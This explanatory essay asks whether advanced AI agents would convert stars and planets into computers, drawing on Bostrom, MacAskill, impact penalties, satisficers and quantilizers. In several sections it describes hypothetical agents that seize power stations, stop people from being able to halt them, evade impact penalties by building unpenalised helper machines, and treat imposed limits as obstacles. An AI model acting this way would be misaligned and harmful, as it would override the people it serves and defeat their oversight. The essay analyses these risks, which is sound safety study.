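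Most people would hesitate to stake a galaxy on a one-in-a-trillion chance, even if the expected value favored it. Philosophers call willingness to take such bets fanaticism. In *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from Forethought, a research group that studies how to make the long-term future go well, William MacAskill counts fanaticism among the main problems with judging worlds by their total wellbeing. The problem comes from the premise that good lives add value without limit. If there is a best possible world and a worst possible one, a chance of *p* can change an expected value by at most *p* times the difference in value between them, so tiny chances no longer dominate.

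### Whether extra lives add value

A couple who decide not to have a child haven't wronged the child, and many people conclude that a life that never begins is no loss to anyone. On this person-affecting view, morality is about the people who exist or who will exist anyway, so it isn't bad if starlight falls on empty planets instead of supporting new lives.

Bostrom worked out what such a view would imply. If none of the six billion people alive when he wrote would live to see the stars settled, the cosmic figures would not count, and extinction would be bad mainly because it would shorten those people's lives by about 40 years each on average. That would be a huge disaster, but he put it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease.

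But Bostrom thought it overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance to breakthroughs, such as slowing ageing, that would let some people now alive benefit. If six billion people shared the Virgo Supercluster, each would have about 1,700 stars. It is unclear how much good that would do them, since somebody as rich as Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than a person of more modest means. He replied that advanced technology may offer better ways to spend resources, such as a much larger mind or a far longer life, and that their benefits may not fall off sharply as people use more resources.

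An agent that cared only about existing people might convert stars into computers for them, if they wanted minds large enough to need that much computation. It would have more reason to hurry than a utilitarian who counts future lives equally, because the people it cares about would be dying while it waited. But it would have to find out what those people want, and it couldn't make up for harming them by creating new people.

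### Whether value grows in proportion to resources

The scale of conversion depends most on the premise that value is limitless. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) asks how hard it would be for a surviving civilisation to reach a future close to the best possible. A summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, explains that if value has no ceiling and grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future must use almost all the resources available. On this view, a civilisation that settles only one galaxy in a hundred misses 99 per cent of the value it could have had, even if it makes each one a paradise.

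That seems wrong to many people. A future in which a vast population of healthy, free and very happy people lives across a few star systems sounds about as good as a future could be. Anyone who agrees is treating value as bounded, with additional resources adding less and less of it.

The case for bounded value rests on more than intuition. MacAskill's draft, which grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, begins from the monoculture problem. In a vast population, everyone has an excellent life and no two lives are much alike. Raising everyone's wellbeing to the level of the happiest person seems an improvement. If everyone is then replaced with an exact copy of that person, the level of wellbeing stays the same, so nearly every standard theory rates the new world as equally good, and therefore better than the original, varied one. The same theories imply that a civilisation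 able to copy digital minds should find whichever life produces the most value from given resources and run as many copies of it as it can, which would create hedonium or something very like it.

MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. On his Saturation View, the possible kinds of experience are like places on a colour wheel, and each good experience lights its own place and the area close by. Every place has a maximum brightness. His toy version has nine places, and a place with total wellbeing *x* has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1), so wellbeing of 1 gives 0.5, wellbeing of 3 gives 0.75, and no amount gives more than 1. Copies of one excellent life can light at most six of the nine places, however many copies there are, while varied lives can approach the full nine.

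This is a strong objection to hedonium but a weak one to computronium. Minds can vary without their hardware varying, because all the differences can be in the programs, as Margolus's crystals of identical elements show. And even if value has a ceiling, the agent may take a long time to get near it. MacAskill's default assumption is that value grows almost in proportion until there are a great many similar experiences, and that each experience covers only a tiny part of the wheel. If there are enough distinct good experiences, filling the wheel could take many galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill also found it surprisingly hard to describe a plausible view on which a near-best future is easy to reach, and their outline of *No Easy Eutopia* covers both bounded and unbounded views.

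The Saturation View has odd implications of its own. A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that if the universe is infinite, and infinitely many people have already had every kind of experience, then each kind already contributes as much value as it can, and nothing anyone does makes any difference. In such a universe, an agent that held the view would have no reason to convert an asteroid into computers, or to help anyone. MacAskill replies in the draft that his theory at least gives every infinite world a definite value, which a simple total doesn't, but this doesn't answer the complaint that one more good life would add nothing. He also admits that the view's implications for very bad worlds are hard to accept.

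### What a well-meaning agent would have to believe

The agent's beliefs about minds and its beliefs about value do different jobs, so they can be combined in several ways:

| What the agent believes | Would it want most of the stars? | What would it build? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can have good lives, and each adds as much as the last | Yes | Computers |
| Only living brains can have good lives, and each adds as much as the last | Yes | Habitats, with computers to run them |
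| Only people who exist anyway matter | Only if they would benefit from that much | Whatever they want, perhaps larger minds |
| Value levels off within one star system | No | A modest number of computers or habitats |
| Value levels off only after many galaxies | Yes | Computers running many kinds of mind, if programs can be conscious |

These answers concern computation as an end, but an agent that had all the good lives it wanted might still build more computers to protect them.

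The agent must also believe that it may do whatever produces the best outcome, which the original argument doesn't state. Theories that add up good lives rank possible worlds, but many people who accept such a ranking think some acts are wrong even if they would bring about the best world. Most people think a surgeon must not take a healthy visitor's organs to save five patients, even if five lives are worth more than one. An agent that accepted such limits would leave inhabited planets alone unless the inhabitants agreed to move. On Bostrom's figures it would give up very little, since the Sun is one star in ten trillion.

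## The view that many agents would not want it

The arguments for conversion describe agents with particular goals. The pi calculator wants something that consists of computing, and the squiggle maximiser wants as much of something as it can get, no matter how late it comes. Sceptics reply that many agents would not have such goals. Bostrom's view that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence allows for such agents, since a superintelligence could care about simple pleasures, or about owning very little.

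### Keeping things as they are

Bostrom pointed out that the same technology can benefit one person and harm another. Mechanised looms made cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers may have had good reason to oppose them. The point is stronger for somebody who wants to weave by hand and doesn't much care about cloth, because a faster loom gives her nothing she wants.

Computers would also be useless for many goals. Someone reading a detective story doesn't want a machine to reveal the murderer early, and Bostrom allowed that some agents have final goals that involve not knowing certain facts. Two friends playing chess would spoil their game by consulting an engine. Turning a valley into processors would defeat the goal of keeping the valley as it is.

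The best reply is Bostrom's argument that an agent that cares only about its home planet would still gather matter elsewhere to protect it. Suppose an agent wants to keep the valley as it is forever. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, and a few telescopes and spacecraft would deal with most of that risk. The Sun is a harder problem, because it brightens by roughly 10 per cent every billion years and will eventually make the Earth too hot. The agent would have to shade the planet, move it or change the Sun. Some people have suggested removing two-thirds of the Sun's mass, which would leave a red dwarf that could burn for about a trillion years. The Earth would then need mirrors or a closer orbit, and its daylight would be redder.

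So an agent that wants to keep one place unchanged can end up engineering on the scale of a star. It doesn't obviously need a star's worth of computers, since none of these projects requires that much computation. But if the agent doesn't care what happens to distant matter, it loses almost nothing by building the computers anyway, in case they help it find a danger it has missed.

The reply fails if the agent cares about the distant matter too. An agent that wants to preserve the night sky, for example, has a reason not to put collectors around the stars in it. But only about 9,000 stars are visible to the naked eye, out of more than 100 billion in the galaxy. An agent that wanted to keep only the visible stars could use nearly all the others, unless it also wanted to keep the pale band of the Milky Way, which is the combined light of stars too faint to see individually.

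It also matters whether the agent wants the stars left alone or only refuses to touch them itself. If it wants them left alone, it has a reason to station probes at every star in case someone else comes to dismantle it. If it only refuses to touch them itself, it has no such reason and can stay at home.

### Agents that discount the future

Stars are far away, so an agent that cares less about things the later they happen might not bother with them. Suppose an agent discounts future goods by 1 per cent a year. A good that arrives in 100 years is worth 37 per cent as much to it as the same good today, and one that arrives in 1,000 years is worth about one 23,000th as much. Matter that takes a million years to collect is worth practically nothing to it.

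Bostrom answered this in a footnote. The agent discounts the cost of a later probe as well as the benefit. Suppose it plans to launch a probe *T* years from now at a cost *c*, and *D* years after launch the probe gains resources worth *b*. If a good keeps a fraction *d* of its value for each year of delay (0.99 in the example), the plan is worth this much today:

*d*^*T* × (*b* × *d*^*D* − *c*)

The launch date *T* appears only outside the brackets, so it can make the plan matter less but can't make a good plan bad. If launching a probe is worthwhile now, launching a similar one in 100 million years will be worthwhile too.

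This is correct only if the term inside the brackets stays positive, which requires the benefit to exceed the cost by a factor of at least (1/*d*)^*D*. Bostrom mentioned this only in passing, as a constant factor. It is constant if every probe takes equally long to produce its benefit, as it would for an agent that makes squiggles on the spot, because each new probe starts from the last star reached and travels only to the next one. If the trip takes 20 years, a discount of 1 per cent a year reduces the benefit by about 18 per cent, and the agent would keep going.

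An agent that cares only about its home planet is different, because the benefits have to come home. If probes travel at half the speed of light and their results return at the speed of light, a star *L* light-years away pays off after 3*L* years, ignoring the time needed to build anything there. The delay therefore grows as the agent expands, and at some distance it stops being worthwhile:

| Discount per year | Limit if a star is worth a million times the probe | Limit if a star is worth twice the probe |
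|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 4,600 light-years | 230 light-years |
| 1 per cent | 460 light-years | 23 light-years |
| 10 per cent | 44 light-years | 2 light-years, short of the nearest star |

So Bostrom's home-planet argument and his footnote don't together show that an impatient agent that cared only about its home planet would keep expanding. Such an agent would eventually stop, but it might reach many stars first, since there are roughly a million within 460 light-years.

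The footnote also leaves open whether the agent would begin. The agent has to spend resources on the first probe, and on the technology behind it, before it gains anything. Bostrom listed a very high discount rate among the reasons a singleton might not develop a technology.

A reader of *Prediction*, the post about the squiggle maximiser, objected that an AI might discount the future too much to spend millions of years thinking before it made anything. The post's writer had limited the prediction to goals with no time constraint and granted that the argument might fail in some cases, but thought the visible universe offered so many more squiggles than the Earth that even a high discount rate would justify waiting for a while. That seems wrong for most of the universe. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, squiggles made a billion years from now are worth less than today's by a factor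 of 10 to the power of 4.4 million, which is more than all the matter in the visible universe could make up for. An impatient agent would wait only for improvements that soon let it make more squiggles from nearby matter.

Impatience is therefore poor protection for the Earth. Sunlight takes only eight minutes to get here, and a project that recovered the resources put into it within ten years would lose less than a tenth of its value at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year. An impatient agent may leave other galaxies alone but still have good reason to use its own planet quickly. *Prediction* also doubts that people should want an AI to discount things like happiness or freedom, and blames climate change largely on people doing something similar.

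### Agents built to leave things alone

Engineers could also try to build an agent that avoids large changes whatever its goal is. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews proposals of this kind, which aim for an AI that does its task and nothing else. This differs from giving an AI the right values. A low-impact agent could care nothing about a forest and still leave it standing, because cutting it down would be a big change.

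The usual method is to subtract a penalty for impact from the agent's score. A small penalty can be enough. Arbital's button-pressing agent would gain only 0.0009 by using up another star, so a penalty of 0.001 per star would stop it from doing so.

A small penalty does much less to restrain a paperclip maximiser. If each paperclip is worth a point and the agent could make 10⁵⁵ of them, a penalty of a billion points is negligible. The designers would have to cap the value of paperclips or make the penalty grow at least as fast as the benefits.

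They would also have to say what counts as impact, and Naiff and Goel found this hard to pin down, especially in a form that engineers could build into an AI. The obvious measures go wrong quickly:

- If impact is the amount of matter the agent moves, a single email that starts a war has almost none.
- If impact is any difference between the world with the agent's action and the world without it, everything has a great deal. Switching on a lamp disturbs the air, and within weeks the weather is different everywhere. An agent with this penalty might do nothing. It might also work hard to put the weather back on its earlier course, which would take a lot of computing.

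A more promising measure is based on changes in the agent's own abilities. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, developed this measure, called attainable utility preservation. The designers choose a range of goals other than the agent's real one. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals if it acted and if it did nothing, and it is penalized for the difference. Making a cup of tea changes these estimates very little, but turning a moon into processors would make the agent better at almost everything, so the penalty would be large.

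This turns instrumental convergence into a safeguard, since the more widely useful a resource is, the larger the agent's penalty for taking it. But the agent might get around the measure by building a second machine that pursues its goal without any penalty. If the second machine doesn't take orders, the first agent's own abilities hardly change, so it incurs little penalty even though the second machine uses up the moon.

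A simpler approach is to give the agent fixed limits, such as a ban on using anything outside one building. The limit works best if the agent wants to keep to it. Bostrom noted that a singleton might have a final value that requires it to abstain from certain technologies, or might have committed itself not to develop one and keep that commitment even when the technology would be convenient. He also argued that agents have reason to protect their final goals from change, because a future self with different goals wouldn't pursue the present ones. An agent that wanted to stay within its limits would therefore try to keep wanting to. If the limit is only an external restraint, however, the agent would treat it as an obstacle.

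A restriction on an agent also has to be worded correctly. An agent forbidden to use matter from beyond the Earth could still turn the Earth into computers, and one required to stay in its building could rent computers elsewhere.

Low-impact agents are clearly possible, since an agent that does nothing is one. It is less clear whether a useful one is possible, because people want AI systems to do things like cure diseases, which change the world greatly. Someone would also have to choose to build one. These designs show that an advanced agent needn't convert anything, but they do little to show that most advanced agents wouldn't.

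### People who would rather stay

Humanity may make the decision itself, or an AI may make it on humanity's behalf. Some people who expect superintelligence soon assume that the planets and the Sun would still be taken apart, for the good of future minds.

One critic, who shares many of their assumptions, found this horrifying. The critic argued that many people, probably the great majority, will want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, and that many will have children there, some of whom will want the same. The critic thought it unlikely that all such communities would die out within 10,000 years, since natural selection on Earth favours communities that want children there. A government that respected these people's rights even a little couldn't take the Sun apart, so futures in which humanity does so would probably involve a dictatorship that killed them or uploaded them into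 computers against their will.

Supporters of dismantling the Sun replied that an artificial lamp could give the Earth the same light with less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so people could carry on farming potatoes and painting. They also argued that people have often felt strongly about a custom and then dropped it when it became impractical, and that no culture gives up 99 per cent of its resources for the sake of tradition. The critic answered that most people don't want a lamp that looks like the Sun and would distrust whoever offered to install one.

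The critic's other argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what people will want in 1,000 years, which nobody can settle. The critic argued that a civilisation would lose very little by leaving the Sun alone. It could put a swarm of collectors around the Sun, thin enough that people on Earth would hardly notice, and use the power to launch probes to Alpha Centauri and other nearby stars, then dismantle those stars instead. The critic guessed that this would delay expansion by a few years at most, and that people would want to spend some years thinking before such a project anyway.

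One supporter replied that even two years matter, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep passing out of reach. A two-year delay would lose 0.00000004 per cent of them, which the supporter put at 200 galaxies with 80 trillion stars. That figure seems to be based on every observable galaxy. Only about 20 billion are close enough to reach, so the loss would be about eight galaxies with perhaps a trillion stars, which is still an enormous number to give up for the sake of one star.

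But leaving the Sun intact may not cause the delay. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that launching probes to all the reachable galaxies would take about as much energy as the Sun gives out in six hours. If their estimate were too low by a factor of 100, it would take 25 days of the Sun's output. The collectors would need raw material, perhaps from Mercury or the asteroids, but not from the Sun. When somebody raised this calculation, the supporter who had counted the lost galaxies accepted that avoiding the loss didn't require taking the Sun apart.

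Another supporter thought that protecting the Sun would hurt the people who stayed behind. The Sun holds more than 99 per cent of the matter in the Solar System. Anybody willing to live as a digital mind could leave for another star, but people who kept their bodies would find travel much harder. If a tenth of humanity stayed, they would remain poor compared with everybody else. The critic doubted that they would notice, since material goods would already be plentiful, and expected them to limit their numbers.

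They would have to limit their population growth sooner or later, whether or not they used the Sun. If each couple has 2.2 children, the population grows by a tenth each generation. At that rate, with 30-year generations, a population of ten billion would grow to need every atom in the observable universe after about 30,000 years.

The critic also suggested that people who loved the Sun could trade some of their wealth to keep it. Suppose each person alive at the start gets an equal share of the universe and may trade it. On the critic's figures, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the reachable universe, and another billionth of the Sun's mass. Together these losses equal the shares of 16 people, so 160 people could cover the year by giving up a tenth of their wealth, and 32,000 people could cover 200 years. That seems feasible if the people who want to stay get equal shares. If most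 of the shares went to digital minds, or to whoever controlled the first superintelligence, they might not have enough to trade.

An AI acting on humanity's behalf would have a further reason to wait. The critic expected that people wouldn't fully trust early superintelligent systems on questions they couldn't check, such as whether an uploaded mind was really the same person. Telling such a system to upload everyone and rebuild the planet would be very unwise if it could start with an empty star system instead.

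This is a good case against dismantling the Sun or the Earth soon, but a weak one against converting planets and stars in general, since the critic was happy for the civilisation to dismantle Alpha Centauri.

### Leaving seven-eighths alone

A proposal from outside the debate about superintelligence would protect much more than the Sun and the Earth. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, the astrophysicist Elvis and the philosopher Milligan (2019) argued that humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material while its economy grows exponentially. They would leave the rest as wilderness, which people could visit and study but not use as a resource. The limit is on the total, so people could use up one asteroid and leave another untouched.

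Their main reason is that people are bad at noticing exponential growth before it is nearly too late. In 1859 somebody released two dozen rabbits in Australia, and six years later there were 22 million. Three doublings earlier there were an eighth as many, which was a lot but not yet a disaster on the same scale. Likewise, once an eighth of the Solar System has been used, only three doublings remain before all of it is.

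Elvis and Milligan considered growth of 3.5 per cent a year, similar to the growth in iron use since the Industrial Revolution. Use would then double every 20 years and reach one-eighth after about 400 years, leaving 60 years to move to an economy that needed no new material. They thought it would be much easier to agree on a limit now, before anyone had a stake in breaking it.

They considered setting the limit lower, but small errors in the growth rate compound. An economy growing at 3 per cent is 19 times larger after a century, and one growing at 3.5 per cent is 31 times larger. Five doublings before the end, the forecast might be so inaccurate that people would dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

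Advanced machines might expand much faster than the iron trade. If factories that built copies of themselves doubled their use of matter every year, the one-eighth limit would leave three years to stop. The underlying argument supports a much stricter limit for this kind of growth, since 60 years' warning would require a limit of about a billionth of a billionth of the material.

The limit would also allow an agent to build a vast amount of computronium. Elvis and Milligan exclude the Sun's material from the total, and would exclude Jupiter too if its gravity made it too hard to mine. If the other giant planets count as exploitable, one-eighth of what remains is about 16 times the mass of the Earth.

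They would allow people to set the principle aside once they could reliably stop growth at any chosen point. A singleton that could plan its use of matter centuries ahead would already have that ability, so their argument gives it no reason to stop at an eighth. It would need some other reason to leave the rest alone, such as thinking that Saturn is worth more as it is.

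## Whether a finished goal stops the agent: the Riemann hypothesis example

Some goals, such as proving a theorem, can be finished, while others, such as keeping a valley as it is, require work forever. An agent that wanted only a proof might seem sure to stop once it had one. The usual test case is an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that a function called the zeta function equals zero only on one particular line, apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understand. If the conjecture is true, the number of primes up to any large number *x* is within roughly the square root of *x* of a standard estimate.

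A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would earn a $1 million prize. An unreleased version of Anthropic's AI model Claude made progress on a related problem about primes, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

### From Minsky to Bostrom

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, may have thought of the example first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook for his suggestion that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. The wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces the idea only "possibly" to him.

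Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, in which somebody asks an AI to solve the problem and it turns all the matter in the Solar System into computronium, killing everyone. Bostrom used the same name in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014). His AI has the final goal of evaluating the hypothesis, and the matter it uses includes the bodies of the people who once cared about the answer. He called this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, which a chapter summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains as building a disproportionately large infrastructure for a simple goal.

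The agent destroys the Earth in Minsky's version of the example and the Solar System in Bostrom's. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom chose the Solar System based on an estimate of how much computing a proof would take.

### While the agent is still searching

An agent that hasn't found a proof has an unfinished goal, so more computing might help it. How much depends on how the agent searches. Suppose it tries every possible proof, written in an alphabet of ten symbols. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates by ten, so a machine ten times as powerful gets one symbol further in the same time. Moving from a 100-megawatt data centre to a machine using the Sun's whole output would get the agent about 18 symbols further, but a formal proof of a hard theorem can run to millions of symbols.

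The agent would therefore need a cleverer method. A clever search might benefit much more from extra machines, because it could follow many promising approaches at once, but nobody knows how much more. Converting a planet into computers might bring the proof forward by centuries or make almost no difference.

The agent might also be able to wait. If its goal is only that a proof is eventually found, it could leave its data centre running for a million years. Its main reason to expand would then be the risk that something stops it first, such as an asteroid strike or a person cutting its power.

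The search might also never end. If the hypothesis is false, a long enough calculation will find a zero off the line. If it is true, there may be no proof from the axioms the agent accepts, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some true statements about numbers can't be proved from any given reasonable set of axioms. In that case, the agent couldn't prove that the search was hopeless either, because proving that no calculation could refute the hypothesis would prove the hypothesis. So a designer who sets an AI to work on a famous problem may wrongly believe that the goal can be finished.

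A designer could avoid this by asking for a year's work on the problem instead of a solution. The agent could then finish its task, but it would still have to decide how much to do within the year.

### Thirty-two paperclips

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom imagined an agent that has just reached its goal of making 32 paperclips. It could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and to correct any mistakes. Then it could run another batch of tests, and then another. Each batch has a much smaller benefit than the one before, but the benefit never reaches zero. The agent would go on testing, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected score.

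An agent may keep working after it reaches its goal because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. In a passage from his 2014 book that IEET quotes, Bostrom argued that whether the agent has reached its goal is an empirical question, on which it has "only uncertain perceptual evidence". A sensible agent would therefore never give failure a probability of exactly zero. Bostrom imagined the AI building a huge computer to clarify its thinking, in case it had failed in some obscure way.

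A valid proof is valid whatever happens in the world, but this problem still applies because the agent has to check the proof on a physical machine that might have a fault. Mathematicians have also had trouble being certain of a proof. After years of work, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then spent about a decade producing a version that computers could check line by line. They finished in 2014 and moved on to other things.

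The wording of a goal affects what an agent does with spare matter. If it wants at least a million paperclips, the easiest way to be surer of success is to make more, as the agent does in Bostrom's book, so it would fill its surroundings with paperclips rather than computers. If it wants exactly 32, extra paperclips would ruin the result, so it would build cameras, scales and processors to inspect the ones it has. An agent that wants a proof would also put its effort into computing, so the Riemann hypothesis is a better example than paperclips for the claim that agents would convert matter into computers.

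The argument holds only if the agent gives up nothing it values by making the extra checks. Bostrom stated this condition in the footnote, but people who retell the argument tend to leave it out. For example, *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, describes an agent that wants ten paperclips and for which it is "always more valuable" to become more certain than to stop. That is false without the condition. Most people check the front door lock once or twice and then go to work, although a third check would make them slightly more certain.

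An agent that wants only a proof seems to lose nothing by using more matter to check it, because it has no other use for the matter. But checking could endanger the goal itself. Suppose an agent wants 32 paperclips to exist at the end of the century and sees only a one-in-a-billion chance that they won't. If it seized a power station to run more tests, people might fight back and destroy the paperclips. If the chance of that were more than one in a billion, the agent would do better to leave the power station alone. This risk restrains the agent only while people can hurt it, and it gives the agent a reason to make sure they can't.

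### How far the checking would go

An invented example gives a sense of how small a loss would stop the agent. Suppose an AI has a proof and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that it contains a mistake. The AI runs on 10⁸ watts, about as much as a large data centre. Each tenfold increase in computing lets it check the proof more thoroughly and cuts its doubt to a tenth of what it was. A correct proof is worth 1 to the agent, and each increase brings a small loss, *c*.

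The first increase cuts the doubt from 0.01 to 0.001, so it is worth 0.009. The second is worth 0.0009, and the *n*th is worth 9 × 10^−(*n*+2). The agent keeps going as long as the next increase is worth more than *c*.

If *c* is 10⁻⁸, the sixth increase is worth 9 × 10⁻⁸ and the agent makes it. The seventh would be worth 9 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than *c*, so the agent stops at 10¹⁴ watts, about five times humanity's power use. If *c* is 10⁻²⁰, it stops after eighteen increases, at 10²⁶ watts, which is about a quarter of the Sun's output and would require a vast swarm of collectors. If *c* is zero, it never stops.

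It may seem odd that going from 10¹⁷ watts, over half the sunlight reaching the Earth, to 10¹⁸ watts should cost the same as enlarging a data centre. If each increase instead costs ten times as much as the one before, the agent stops much sooner:

| Cost of the first increase | Stopping point if every increase costs the same | Stopping point if each costs ten times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁴ W, five times humanity's power use | 10¹¹ W, a 200th of humanity's power use |
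| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁶ W, a quarter of the Sun's output | 10¹⁷ W, over half the sunlight reaching the Earth |
| Zero | None | None |

So the agent stops if it cares at all about the resources it uses, but it may care so little that stopping makes no practical difference to anyone on Earth.

Less effective checking can lead the agent to use more computing, because each check leaves more doubt to reduce. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing only halves the doubt, and that each increase carries a penalty of 10⁻⁸. The agent then makes nineteen increases instead of six and ends up using 10²⁷ watts, more than the Sun puts out. Extra computing becomes worthless only when it stops reducing the doubt. For example, the agent cannot find out by computing whether its makers typed in the wrong conjecture if the only people who knew are dead.

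An agent can also become more certain without more hardware, by checking again on the same machine. If each run misses a mistake one time in ten, and the misses are independent, eighteen runs in the original data centre reduce the doubt as much as eighteen tenfold increases in size. An agent with plenty of time would therefore have little reason to build anything. It would want more hardware mainly for doubts that repetition can't remove, such as a flaw in the machine's design, and a second data centre with a different design would deal with many of those. The example of the growing computer thus makes the conversion claim look stronger than it is. But if extra hardware has no downside for the agent, it may as well build more and repeat the check too.

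### Capping the score

A bounded utility doesn't prevent this by itself. The score of the agent in the example can't exceed 1, yet its energy use still reaches a quarter of the Sun's output when costs are low enough. Like Arbital's button-pressing agent, it can always use more certainty that it has achieved its goal, even though it has no use for more of the thing it wants.

A cap does make a small penalty effective. To keep the agent at or below 10¹³ watts, about half of humanity's power use, the designer must make the sixth increase not worthwhile. A penalty of one ten-millionth of the proof's value is enough.

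A penalty of one ten-millionth is small, but it is hard to attach to the right thing, a problem that designers of low-impact agents also face. If it applies to electricity, for example, the agent may find a source that nobody thought to include. A penalty large enough to allow for such omissions could discourage the agent from checking its work, though people would probably rather have a proof with a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake than lose the planet.

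A deadline is another kind of limit. Suppose the agent's score depends only on what it has handed over by Friday. After Friday, nothing it does can change the score, so it gains nothing by checking further. But an expected-utility maximiser would also have no reason to prefer doing nothing, so the designer would have to add a slight preference for it. The agent might also do something drastic before the deadline.

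### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in the 1950s to describe how people usually choose. They look through the options until they find one that meets their standard, then take it without comparing all of them. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* cited Simon to argue that a sensibly designed mind would work this way too. Another doubted that anyone would pay for the electricity to run a machine that never stopped optimising.

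IEET describes two ways of applying the idea to the paperclip maker, and Bostrom's replies to them. One is to give the agent a target range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom replies with the argument about doubt, and he is correct. An agent that does everything it can to make sure it is within the range is still a maximiser, because it maximises the probability of success even though its utility is bounded.

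The designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. The argument about doubt doesn't apply to such an agent, called a satisficer, because it needs no further checks once it is 95 per cent sure. Bostrom replies that the agent might not choose a plan that people would find natural. It might happen to choose one that involves dismantling the Earth, since that plan would be good enough too.

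This reply is weaker because it shows only that a satisficer could convert the planet. Many other plans would also be good enough, and which one it takes depends on the order in which it thinks of them. People tend to think of easy plans first, and a machine that looked at plans in order of resource use, starting with the least, would do the same. But it would need a good measure of resources, which brings back the problem of deciding what to count against a plan.

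The threshold is a more serious problem. Suppose a data centre has a 40 per cent chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and a planet-sized computer has a 96 per cent chance. A satisficer with a threshold of 30 per cent could accept the data centre, but one with a threshold of 95 per cent would have to reject it and might go on to take the planet. To set a safe threshold, the designer would need to know how hard the Riemann hypothesis is to prove, and nobody does. A designer could tell the agent to give up if it found no acceptable plan within its present means, but then that instruction, more than the threshold, would be keeping the agent from taking the planet.

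Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that satisficers might turn into maximisers. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program could plan to become a maximiser with the same goal. The maximiser would do at least as well as the satisficer, so if any plan is good enough, this one probably is. This plan may also be easy to find, since it needs only a small change to the program instead of a long series of steps.

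Armstrong is right that nothing in a satisficer's goal counts against becoming a maximiser. An agent usually has reason to protect its final goals, but this change would leave the final goal the same and alter only how the agent chooses. That doesn't mean a satisficer would try to become a maximiser. If it already had a good enough plan, it would have no reason to look for another. The danger is greatest when it has no such plan, because it is then searching for anything that would improve its chances. Armstrong doesn't establish how often a satisficer would find the plan of becoming a maximiser before a harmless one, which depends on design details that the general definition leaves open.

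### Picking at random among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a compromise between choosing the best plan and choosing any acceptable one. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary plans and a probability for each, such as the chance that a person given the task would try it. It ranks the plans by how well it expects them to work, keeps the top slice, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

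Suppose the slice is the top 1 per cent. Together, those plans had a probability of 0.01 and now have a probability of 1, so each is 100 times as likely as it was among ordinary plans. The quantilizer never chooses plans outside the slice. If one ordinary plan in a billion is a catastrophe, the quantilizer will therefore choose a catastrophe at most once in ten million times. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are catastrophic, or why, which is an advantage over writing a list of forbidden actions.

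Quantilization suits goals that can be finished. People who finish a proof usually check it, send it to a journal and stop. A quantilizer that imitated them would check about as carefully as the most careful 1 per cent, and would not build a star-sized computer, because people don't do that.

Its weakness is that the same factor limits its chance of success. If one ordinary plan in a million would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859, the quantilizer's chance of proving it is at most 1 in 10,000. The designer could take a narrower slice of plans, but that weakens the guarantee by the same proportion. With the top billionth, the one-in-a-billion catastrophe could become certain. So a quantilizer is a good choice only when successful plans are much more common than disastrous ones, but people most want advanced AI for problems where successful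 plans are very rare.

The risk also grows with repeated use. If each use has a one-in-ten-million risk, a million uses carry a risk of up to about 10 per cent. The quantilizer must also choose among whole plans. If it chooses each step separately and takes the top 1 per cent every time, a sequence of ten steps can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as it was among ordinary plans, and the guarantee no longer limits the risk.

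Nobody has settled where the ordinary plans should come from. Records of human behavior can supply plans for tasks people already do, but they contain few for running a moon-sized fusion reactor. If the designer uses random instructions instead, nearly all the plans do nothing, and the few that achieve anything may be dangerous in unfamiliar ways. A much more capable machine may also cause harm by carrying out plans that would be harmless for a person.

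### Whether the agent would know what people meant

An obvious objection is that a machine clever enough to rebuild the Solar System would surely know that nobody wanted it rebuilt for the sake of a proof.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* agrees with much of this. He thought the catastrophe could happen in two ways. In the first, an AI overlooks the consequences of its plan, which he considered unlikely for an AI able to convert the Solar System. Even a crude measure, such as how many grams of matter an action would affect, could alert it to the need for more thought. An AI prone to such oversights would also make many smaller mistakes in the laboratory, which would give its makers some warning.

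Alternatively, the makers might give the AI the proof as its top-level goal. They want the proof as a means to something else, such as telling somebody the answer, and wouldn't kill six billion people to get it. The AI would receive the goal without that background. Yudkowsky thought this mistake would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but that milder versions were common among people who wanted to control AI by giving it fixed orders.

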